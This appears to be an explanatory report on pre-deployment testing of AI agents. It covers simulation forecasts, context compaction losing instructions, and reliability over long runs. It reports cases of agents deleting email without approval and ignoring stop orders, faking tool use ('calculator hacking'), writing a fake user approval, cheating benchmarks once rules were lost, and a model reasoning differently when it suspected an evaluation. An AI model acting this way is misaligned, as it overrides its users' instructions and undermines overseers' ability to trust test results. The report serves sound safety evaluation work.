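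For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its hypotheses and forecasts in advance, then revised the forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results. The main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a guess that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the hypothesis failed. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the other nine, where the small changes made the "no change" guess hard to beat.

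The team also predicted that the simulation would forecast rates more accurately than the difficult prompts. It did so in six of nine categories, and the overall difference was barely statistically significant. However, the researchers corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results, so they don't treat the result as confirming their prediction.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The previous model's rate of 11 would have been a much better guess, and a team that relied on the forecast would have expected a large fall from that rate when it was about to triple. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between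 the simulation and the live service. When they compared simulations only with each other, which removed those differences, the largest error was a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause, a difference in how the simulation generated replies, so later forecasts may be better.

### How rare a failure the simulation can find

The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour in more than about 0.003% of cases after release. An automated search of roughly 700,000 real conversations found none. The threshold follows from the sample size and the researchers' assumption that their search would notice any kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. A kind with a rate of 0.00286% would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations and would have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to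 ten such kinds, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

The assumption that the search finds every problem that appears ten times is hard to check. The main evidence for it is that the same kind of search, applied to a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have found calculator hacking before that model's release. But calculator hacking was fairly common in GPT-5.1, and a subtler problem might be harder to recognise.

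Even a perfect search would leave room for many failures at scale. At a rate of 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000, a service that handles a billion messages a day would produce nearly 29,000 failures daily. OpenAI says the simulation can measure how often a behaviour occurs before release only down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. The company therefore still uses adversarial testing to look for rare, severe failures.

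*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to decide when to stop looking for new kinds of failure. The method builds on the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the number of kinds seen exactly once. If the chain's testers had seen six kinds of failure once each in 3,000 runs, they could expect about six in 3,000 further runs, or 0.2%, to show a new kind. Testers who check this estimate repeatedly and stop as soon as it looks good will tend to stop too early. Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit on the rate of new kinds that remains valid however often the testers check. They tried the method on records of real coding agents. The limit doesn't cover how severe a new kind of failure would be, so one could still be the deletion of the payment database.

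### Tests that a model can recognise

Replaying real conversations also gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested than a small set of handwritten tests would. A model that detects such signs may behave better than it would in real use, which would make the results too optimistic.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and runs, and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. It classed 5.4% of the real traffic and 5.1% of the simulated traffic as tests. For the standard evaluations, including coding problems, mathematics questions and tests for deception, the figure was 98.9% to 100%. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

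A model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. On real traffic, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that someone might be evaluating its alignment in only 0.018% of cases. It did so in 27% of cases in tests designed to reveal scheming, and never in a standard set of coding problems. Such thoughts were therefore most common in the tests where an accurate result matters most. According to the models that monitored this reasoning, they also influenced GPT-5.2's decisions more in the alignment tests than in simulated conversations.

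A pilot with real invoices largely avoids this problem. A test with 40 invented emails from "Test Supplier Ltd", each for exactly £100, still has it, and adding more emails of the same sort won't help. If the managers plant duplicate invoices in the pilot to find out whether anyone notices, the duplicates should look like the dairy's real invoices, so that neither the agent nor the bookkeepers can easily tell they are part of a test.

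### Why agents are harder to simulate

The text of a chat usually contains most of what a new model needs to write the next reply, but an agent's run also depends on mailboxes, bank accounts and files that change over time. If the chain replays last Monday's invoice run with a new model, the model may open a message that the old one skipped. The record of the run doesn't include that message, and the bookkeeper may have deleted it since. If the managers connect the new model to the real bank instead, it will pay the dairy again. Williams and colleagues make the same point about unreleased models in general, because running one on real systems could cause the harm that the simulation is supposed to predict.

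To solve this, the researchers had another model simulate the tools. When the new agent requests a search or runs a command, the simulator writes a plausible result. They tested this on about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees using Codex. GPT-5.4 had produced the original runs, and the then-unreleased GPT-5.5 took over for the last turn of each.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, a real ending and a simulated one, and asked which was real. If the simulator were perfect, the judge would be wrong half the time. With the basic simulator, it was wrong in only 11.6% of cases. The researchers then gave the simulator the record of the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. When the simulator had all of these, the judge was wrong in 49.5% of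 cases.

That is a large improvement, but the judge could assess only whether a result was plausible. A simulated bank balance of £58,000 looks as realistic as the true £60,000, but the difference could decide whether a payment goes through. Better evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4 itself, which gave rates of misbehaviour close to those in real use. But a new model is harder to simulate than the one that produced the original runs. The more its actions differ from the old model's, the less useful the old record is for simulating what the tools would have returned.

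Code is also a convenient case because developers store every version and can restore a project to its state at a given moment. The researchers used only runs for which they had the full state of the code. Few companies could restore a mailbox, a supplier's website and a bank account to how they were at a given moment last week.

A replay also has to start from something that already happened. If the largest mailbox in the chain's pilot held 40 messages, replaying the pilot's records with any model will not show what happens when the agent faces 9,000 messages at year's end.

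## What goes wrong when a task outgrows the agent's context window?

A larger mailbox can change what an agent does even when its instructions stay the same. In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on Yue's Mac mini, to go through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same routine had worked for weeks in a test inbox. In the real inbox, the agent started deleting mail without asking.

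Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's post and screenshots. In one command, the agent set out to delete everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. She told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, but it carried on until she ran to the computer.

Yue said the real inbox was "too huge and triggered compaction". Compaction replaces an agent's earlier history with a summary, and Yue said the instruction to wait was lost in the process. This explanation fits how the software works, but it rests on Yue's own account and screenshots. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* notes that its reporters could not verify what happened to the inbox. Reports disagree about the damage. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw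 AI Agent* (2026) mentions hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which relies on a single news report, records only an attempt to delete them. Compaction also doesn't easily explain why the agent ignored three orders to stop, because it removes old messages and those orders were new.

### How compaction works

When the history reaches a set number of tokens, the program that runs the agent pauses the task and has a language model, often the same one, summarise the work so far. The program then replaces the older messages with the summary and lets the agent continue. OpenClaw's documentation describes a version that is on by default and keeps the most recent messages intact. If the window fills again, the program repeats the process, and the new summary has to cover the previous summary as well as everything since.

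In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had several models summarise histories of about 100,000 tokens. The summaries were typically between 350 and 860 tokens long, or roughly a page of text.

The inbox in one of their experiments held 460 emails and about 157,000 tokens, or about 340 tokens per email. Suppose the emails in the bookkeeper's mailbox are just as long, and the instruction and the agent's tool descriptions take up another 5,000 tokens. The context window holds 200,000 tokens, and the program compacts the history when the window is 90% full, the default in the testing software of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Each summary takes 1,000 tokens.

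| | 40 messages | 9,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the messages | 13,600 | 3,060,000 |
| Most tokens in the window at once | 18,600 | 180,000 |
| Compactions with a 200,000-token window | 0 | 17 |
| Compactions with a million-token window | 0 | 3 |

The first compaction comes at about the 515th message, or sooner if the agent's own calls and notes are counted. A pilot of 300 runs on 40-message mailboxes covers 12,000 messages in all, more than the run at year's end. But every run starts with an almost empty window and ends at about a tenth of the compaction threshold, so none of them can lose an instruction to compaction. The rule of three still gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but only for mailboxes that fit in the window.

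A bigger context window can hold a longer task, but a long enough task will still outgrow it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code says that compaction works the same way in models with a million-token window.

### How often an instruction disappears

Wang and colleagues built their inbox to re-create Yue's case. They told an agent based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the program compacted it. After that, a scripted user said "Keep going" or something similar, and never approved a deletion.

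The agent deleted no emails before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, it deleted at least one email in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted email in two of those, compared with 28 of the other 75. These results are weaker evidence than 100 independent sessions would be, because the researchers made only 20 summaries and continued from each one five times.

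They then tested 15 other instructions, such as "use metric, not imperial" and a request to see every email before it goes out. On average, the summaries kept 17% of them. Most of the summaries came from fairly small models, but GPT-5.4-mini also kept under 7% on one type of conversation, though it kept as many as 98% on another. Real instructions from software developers were kept somewhat more often than the invented ones, but no method kept more than 29% of them. An instruction was more likely to be kept if the user called it important or repeated it, but most still disappeared.

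Some summaries of 10,000-token histories kept about 90% of instructions, but the share fell as the histories grew. The summaries stayed about the same length, so those of longer histories had to leave more out. A tester who triggers compaction early, in a small mailbox, will therefore overestimate how many instructions survive it.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether seven models would still follow a rule after compaction. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, continued with routine work, and ended with a request for what the rule forbade. The models never broke the rule while the full history was in the window, but they broke it in 30% of sessions after a single compaction. When Chen gave them no rule, they took the action it would have forbidden in 47% of sessions.

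The experiment's 1,323 sessions were split across seven conditions, so the 30% comes from 189 sessions, or 27 for each model. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after compaction, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each broke one in 59% of sessions. Samples of 27 are too small to rank the models precisely. In a larger run with five of the models, the overall rate of rule-breaking rose by 37 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 31 to 43.

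Most of the rise came from local rules. Violations went up by 50 points for five company policies, such as writing only in English or getting approval for purchases above $100, but by only 6 points for four general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database. Models are already trained to avoid deleting production databases, so they hardly need the reminder, but general training can't teach a model that a particular company requires approval for purchases above $100. Violations of that rule, the one closest to the bookkeeper's, rose by 43 points. A pilot that checks only for obviously dangerous actions could easily miss such violations.

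### Deletion or length?

A model might break a rule because the history has become long, even if the rule is still there. To separate this effect from that of deleting the rule, Chen tested GLM-5.1 in three situations. The model never broke the rule when it worked from an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens that included it. It broke the rule 60% of the time when it worked from a summary that left the rule out, but the violations stopped when Chen added the rule to that summary. The two summaries were nearly the same length, so length can't explain the difference. But 5,900 tokens is a short history for an agent, and this test doesn't show how well GLM-5.1 would follow a visible rule after 100,000.

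Chen also had models work from each other's summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the local rules in 7% of sessions when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93% with its own summaries to 13% with GLM-5.1's. Each pairing had only 15 sessions, but gaps that large are unlikely to be chance. So if the chain switches to a cheaper model for writing summaries after the pilot, the same agent may start to break rules it followed before.

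Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, so the 30% is not a forecast for any product. With a 300-word limit, 88% of the rules remained and the violation rate was 7%. With a 15-word limit, 23% remained and the rate was 28%. But these sessions had only one compaction. In a separate test with four in a row, the violation rate reached 78%, and the year-end mailbox would go through 17 compactions.

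### Why benchmark scores barely change

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that compaction mostly didn't hurt the performance of the best models they tested, despite how much it removes. They gave agents tasks that take hours, such as reproducing a machine-learning paper or rebuilding an existing program without seeing its code, and varied the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Scores hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows, even though GPT-5.4 went through about 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, did worse at reproducing papers when compaction came early.

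The program-building task had three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. The researchers found that summaries omitted an average of 0.92 of these rules after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth, even though the instructions for writing them explicitly called for the user's constraints. Once a summary omits a rule, the next one has no source from which to restore it.

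With Claude Opus 4.6, the average summary left out 0.51 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 with GPT-5.4 and 2.73 with GPT-5.3-Codex.

The benchmark score doesn't reflect this because it measures whether the finished program passes its tests. After a compaction, the agent can reread its files and work out what is left to do, but those files don't contain the rule against using the internet. Losing that rule doesn't lower the score and might even raise it, since downloading the original is a quick way to pass. When Salle and colleagues scored rule-breaking runs as zero, scores fell as compactions accumulated. But the runs with more compactions were also longer, so compaction may not have been the cause.

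Developers now train models to write better summaries, mostly by rewarding them for completing the task. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) raised a model's score on a standard set of coding problems by 6.6 percentage points, and the developers of GLM-5.2, a large open model, have adopted the method. *RECAP* (2026) points out that a reward for finishing the task gives only indirect feedback on the summaries. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a new test of compaction, also scores whether the agent completes its task. A summary that omits the user's conditions could score well on all of these measures if it still helps the agent finish.

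### Whether agents break the rules they lose

Benchmarks give all their rules at the start, but real users add instructions as they go. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real sessions between programmers and a coding agent, and found 269 instructions that still applied when the session was compacted into a summary. The summaries left out 19% of them. They omitted 6% of descriptions of what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of limits on what to touch. The bookkeeper's "ask before paying anything over £1,000" is the kind of instruction that the summaries left out more often.

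A lost rule does no harm until the agent has an occasion to break it. The studies differ greatly on how often that happens.

| | Rules missing from the summary | Violations when the rule was there | Violations when it was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, five models | 78% | 0% | 38% |
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | 75% | 8% | 37% |
| Salle and colleagues, program-building | 79% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
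| Salle and colleagues, real sessions | 19% | 19% | 29% |

(Chen's figures include some sessions in which planted text encouraged the model to leave the rule out.)

In both of Salle and colleagues' comparisons, agents broke rules more often when the rules were missing from their context, but the differences could easily be chance. The researchers do not claim that losing a rule caused violations. It usually can't have caused Claude Opus 4.6's, because in 10 of its 12 cheating runs on the main tasks, the model broke a rule before the first compaction.

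Differences in test design probably explain most of the gap between 38% and 0.6%. Chen ended every session with a request for the forbidden action, and an agent sorting an inbox always has mail it could delete. An agent rebuilding a program may have no reason to go online between one compaction and the next. In the real sessions, half of the lost instructions never became relevant again. The year-end invoice run is more like Chen's test, because a mailbox with 9,000 messages will almost certainly contain bills over £1,000.

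All the models in these experiments are older than GPT-6 Astra. Newer models may write better summaries, but agents can still lose track of their task. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, quotes an OpenAI report from October 2026 about one of the company's own agents. After its context was reset, the agent took up an unrelated malicious task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to an email, but never ran them.

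### Long histories without compaction

A larger context window delays compaction, but a rule can lose its effect even while it is still in the window. Models become less accurate as the text gets longer, even when it contains everything they need, an effect researchers call "context rot". *Slipstream* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which accuracy dropped by between 13.9% and 85%.

The decline seems to affect prohibitions more than requirements. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 4,416 scripted sessions in which one of 12 models investigated a fault on a website. Early on, the model read a file with eight rules. Three were requirements, such as putting an incident number in every reply, and five were prohibitions, such as not using bullet points. Later, a request for a detailed report gave the model a chance to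 break all eight.

Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of its reports when the request came at the fifth turn, but in only 33% when it came at the sixteenth. It still included the incident number every time at the sixteenth turn. Two of the other three models with detailed results showed the same pattern, while the fourth, Gemma 4 31B, almost never broke a rule. The histories reached only about 35,000 tokens, so the models' context windows were mostly empty. A manager who checks that the agent completes every required step could miss that it has started breaking prohibitions.

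Gamage used bullet points because a simple program can detect them reliably. Gamage did not test whether compliance with a ban on deleting mail or paying large bills would decline at the same rate.

A short pilot is more likely to reveal this decline than to reveal a loss through compaction, which has no effect until the history reaches the threshold. Mistral Large 3 already broke the bullet-point rule in 27% of reports at the fifth turn, so a brief trial would have exposed the problem, though not how much worse it would get. Testers may still underestimate the decline if they fill a mailbox with meaningless text to make it bigger. Gamage lengthened histories by adding descriptions of extra tools, and in two models realistic descriptions did more harm than neutral ones of similar length.

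Context rot also makes it hard to choose when to compact. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that if the program waits until the window is nearly full, the agent spends many steps working with outdated or mistaken text. If the program compacts at fixed intervals, it may do so halfway through a subtask and remove something the agent still needs. Frequent compaction also gives the agent more chances to lose a rule. Long runs also accumulate ordinary mistakes, which neither a bigger window nor a better summary would prevent.

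### Putting the rules back

If compaction causes violations by deleting the rules, the program can keep a separate copy and insert it after every compaction. Chen calls this pinning. It added only about 47 tokens each time and eliminated violations in all seven models. The agents still completed 99% of similar requests that the rules allowed, so pinning didn't make them overcautious.

Wang and colleagues got a weaker result when they repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction. The agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions, compared with 30 without the reminder. In one session it wrote something that resembled the user's approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. Chen's agents made only one decision, soon after reading the pinned rule. Wang and colleagues' agent kept working, in some cases for tens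 of thousands of tokens, so the reminder's effect may have weakened over time, as that of Gamage's rules did. Chen's study and theirs also used different models.

Pinning requires the program to identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message and keep a list of lasting instructions. The list captured between 90% and 95% of them, depending on the type of conversation. The researchers then asked a model to choose between two responses, only one of which followed the instruction. It chose correctly at least 93% of the time when given the list, but only about 54% of the time when given an ordinary summary, which is little better than guessing.

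A pinned rule is still text, and other text can contradict it. When a later message falsely claimed to come from the operator and withdrew the rule, Chen's agents broke it in 17% of sessions. This fell to 10% with an added note that nothing in the conversation could override the rule.

### Using the system message

The system message is text that the operator supplies before the conversation starts, and many programs don't compact it. Chen gave three models the same rules in different places. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rules were in the system message, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when they were in a user's message, 45 in the agent's stored memory and 33 in a tool's output.

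When Claude Code compacts a conversation, it reloads the project's main instruction file, but rules in a subfolder's instruction file get summarised with everything else. Those rules return only when the agent works with files in that subfolder again. Anthropic therefore advises users to put lasting rules in the main file. An OpenClaw maintainer gives similar advice in VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, warning that instructions typed into the chat don't survive compaction.

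The chain could put the £1,000 rule in the system message for all 200 branches. But the operator writes the system message in advance, so it can't include what a bookkeeper decides during a run, such as "don't pay the builder until the roof stops leaking". The model might also stop following a rule in the system message when the history gets very long. Gamage's study doesn't show whether this happens, because its rules were in a file that the model read.

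### Enforcing the rule in the tool

Pinning a rule or putting it in a system message still relies on the model to follow it, whereas a permission check enforces it. Suppose the payment tool rejects any amount over £1,000 unless the bookkeeper has approved it in a separate window. At year's end, the agent tries to pay the £14,000 bill because its summary no longer mentions the limit. The tool rejects the payment, and the bill stays unpaid until the bookkeeper looks at it. The rejection is also added to the agent's history, which puts the rule back in its context.

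The delete tool in Wang and colleagues' experiment carried out every call immediately. Requiring the user's approval first would have prevented the unauthorised deletions in all 30 sessions, and in the 13 where a reminder wasn't enough. Writing about OpenClaw, VelvetShark likewise argues that prompts can't enforce anything and that real safety needs permission gates and restrictions on tools.

A tool can easily check an amount or a recipient, but not whether the roof has stopped leaking. Many of the instructions that summaries lose most often, such as how to go about the work, are hard to express as permissions. Approval requests also take attention, and people who receive too many may stop reading them. The chain would probably do best to use permission checks for payments and deletions, where mistakes do serious damage, and rely on pinning for the rest.

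Whichever remedy it chooses, the chain needs to test it in a run where compaction happens. Zava recommends forcing a reset in a test system and watching what the agent does next. In the pilot, the managers could lower the threshold to 10,000 tokens, so that compaction happens after about 15 messages. This would show whether the remedy works at all. But because summaries of short histories lose fewer instructions, a good result would not be enough to approve the agent for 9,000 messages. Approval would require at least one trial on a full-size mailbox that has a bill over £1,000 near the end.

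## Why do long runs fail in ways that short tests do not show?

Even if every instruction stays in the context window, a long run gives an agent more chances to make an ordinary mistake. Suppose the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps don't affect each other, and a single mistake ruins the run. A run of *H* steps then succeeds with probability *p*ᴴ. Half of all runs will have failed by step 69 if the agent is 99% reliable per step, and by step 693 if it is 99.9% reliable.

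Over ten steps, the first agent succeeds 90% of the time and the second 99%. A manager who tries the first agent ten times has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. A pilot of 300 ten-step runs would show the difference, since the first agent would fail about 29 times and the second about three. But the bookkeeper's year-end run over 9,000 messages could easily take 10,000 steps, and at that length much smaller differences in reliability matter.

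| Success per step | Ten-step run succeeds | Half of runs have failed by | 10,000-step run succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | step 69 | practically never |
| 99.9% | 99% | step 693 | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | step 6,931 | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | step 69,315 | 90% |

The agent in the third row has a 74% chance of completing 300 ten-step runs without a failure, and the one in the last row has a 97% chance. After a pilot with no failures, the managers couldn't tell which of the two they had.

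By the same arithmetic, an improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step looks negligible on a short test but lets an agent run ten times as long before it fails, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

### The half-life model

Steps are hard to compare between tasks, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures a task's length by the time a human would need. Ord assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that time, however far it has already got. As with radioactive decay, this gives each agent a half-life *h*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5 to the power *t*/*h*. Doubling the length squares the chance, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a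 two-hour task.

On this model, METR's 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. The agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third that long, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is roughly 0.5, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth that long. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would therefore be 80% reliable on tasks of just under four hours, and 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes.

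METR measured a time horizon of roughly twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test contains few very long tasks and that the time a human would need is a guess for many of them. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the horizons of stronger models are even harder to measure.

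### Where the data fit and where they don't

The half-life model, which assumes a constant chance of failure, fitted METR's early data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the model predicted an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, reports that AI models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while the half-life model predicts about three times. Agents were less reliable on moderately long tasks than the half-life model implies.

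In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord gave up the hypothesis that the chance of failure per minute is constant after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve. The curve has an extra parameter, *k*, which is 1 if this chance is constant and below 1 if it falls as the task goes on. *k* was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

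Other curves fit about as well. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like an opponent's rating in chess. In the simplest version, the chance of success is *h*/(*h* + *t*), where *t* is the task's length and *h* is the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one. METR fits a more general curve, in which the horizon at success rate *p* is *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β), where β describes how steeply success falls with length (METR, 2026).

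The choice of curve matters most at high reliability, as the results for an agent with a 12-hour horizon show.

| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant chance of failure | 3 h 52 min | 10 min |
| METR's curve, if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one | 3 h | 7 min |
| METR's curve, if it is a sixth | 2 h | 2 min |
| Falling chance of failure, *k* = 0.6 | 1 h 49 min | 37 seconds |

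The longest 99% horizon in the table is 17 times the shortest. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Yet a chain that pays thousands of invoices needs at least 99% reliability, and its managers can't work out how long a task they can safely assign by extrapolating from the 50% horizon.

The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. This pattern doesn't fit a constant chance of failure per minute. The human times may also be wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between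 two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but have little effect on how fast they grow.

Real work also seems harder than METR's self-contained tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At 80% success, the METR-scale estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated those estimates from other benchmarks, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the gap is much larger than the differences between the curves in the table.

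### Does an agent get safer as it goes?

The average chance of failure per step can fall over a long run even when no agent gets safer. If an agent did get safer as it worked, one that had survived the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second. But the average can also fall because some tasks are easier than others. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step on half its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. On average, it would complete 63% of ten-step tasks and 47% of 20-step tasks. If the chance of failure were constant and the same for every task, the second figure would be 39% (0.627 squared). The actual figure is higher because the runs that last are mostly on easy tasks, even though the agent doesn't improve along the way.

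Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that time horizon curves like METR's cannot rule out a chance of failure that rises during a task. Repeated runs of the same task can help show how the chance of failure changes as the task goes on. In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that it falls. That analysis assumes that the beginning of a long task is as hard as a short task, so Zhao tested this in four experiments.

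In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to do a chain of simple calculations, each starting from the previous result. The 24-step task was identical to the first half of the 48-step task. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Among runs in a later experiment that were correct through step 18, 1.8% had an error in steps 19 to 24 when the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% when it continued to step 48. A second model did even worse on the shared steps when the task was twice as long.

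Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although for Qwen3-8B these added only 144 tokens. The tests were arithmetic puzzles with no tools, and an agent reading a mailbox may respond differently to length. Still, a pilot on 40 messages may not predict how well an agent will handle even the first 40 messages of 9,000. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, with the correct starting value, its failure rate fell to about that of a short task. The chain could likewise split the year-end mailbox into batches of 40 messages, as long as someone or something checks each batch before the next begins.

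### How mistakes lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested how long a model could carry out instructions when the task required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best in this experiment, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which the simple formula doesn't account for.

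To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones, or made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. This is likely because training teaches language models to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of errors probably continues with more errors.

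Making the models larger fixed only one of these problems. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct, but errors in the history still made them worse. A short trial of such a model could be misleading, because most of its runs would end before the first mistake could cause others.

Models did better when they reasoned, which means working through a problem in writing before answering. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, even very large models could add up no more than six numbers with 80% accuracy. With it, GPT-5 could add up 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add up 120. By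 the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

Even when an agent reasons, its earlier steps can still influence later ones. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) had GPT-5.2 predict eight moves of a puzzle at a time, and the later moves were much more reliable if the first was right. An office agent also can't ignore its earlier results the way the Qwen3 models did, because it has to keep track of which bills it has already paid.

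### Goal drift and faulty notes

An agent can also drift from its original goal without making any obvious mistake. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay invoices when they fall due, so the shop keeps its cash as long as possible. One supplier complains about a late payment, and the agent pays its next bill a few days early. The agent then follows that example with other suppliers, and after some weeks it pays every invoice on arrival. The instruction may still be in the context window, unlike one lost to compaction, but the agent's recent actions increasingly contradict it, and each looks reasonable compared with the one before.

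Self-conditioning is a plausible cause of such goal drift, since a model that continues a pattern of wrong sums may also continue a pattern of early payments. Sinha and colleagues similarly connect self-conditioning to earlier studies in which models' personalities shifted during long conversations. But their task had no goal to drift away from, so it can't show how often drift happens. To catch drift, the managers would have to compare the agent's latest actions with the original instruction, because comparing this week's payments with last week's would miss it.

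An error can persist after a run ends if the agent saves it in a file that it reads at the start of every run. Sinha and colleagues found that removing the earlier turns from a model's context reduced self-conditioning, but this would not remove an error from the file. Suppose that once in 1,000 runs, the agent writes something false in its notes about suppliers, and nobody corrects it. At 60 runs per branch per month, about 3% of the runs in the first month would start from notes with at least one error. By the twelfth month, about half would, even though the agent makes new errors at the same rate.

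Adding branches to a four-week pilot wouldn't reveal this growth, because each new branch starts with empty notes. A quicker test would be to give the agent a year's worth of notes containing a few deliberate errors and see whether it detects the errors.

### Agents that correct themselves

The formula *p*ᴴ treats every mistake as final, but an agent can often find and undo its mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake in one step in 100 but repairs 90% of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting mistake. Half of its runs then reach step 693 without a lasting mistake, compared with step 69 if it repaired none. METR's staff read transcripts of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake, while the older GPT-4 often repeated the action that had failed.

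People's success also declines more slowly than the half-life model predicts. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours. If their chance of failure were constant over time, they would complete about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, although mixing the results of stronger and weaker people could produce the same pattern.

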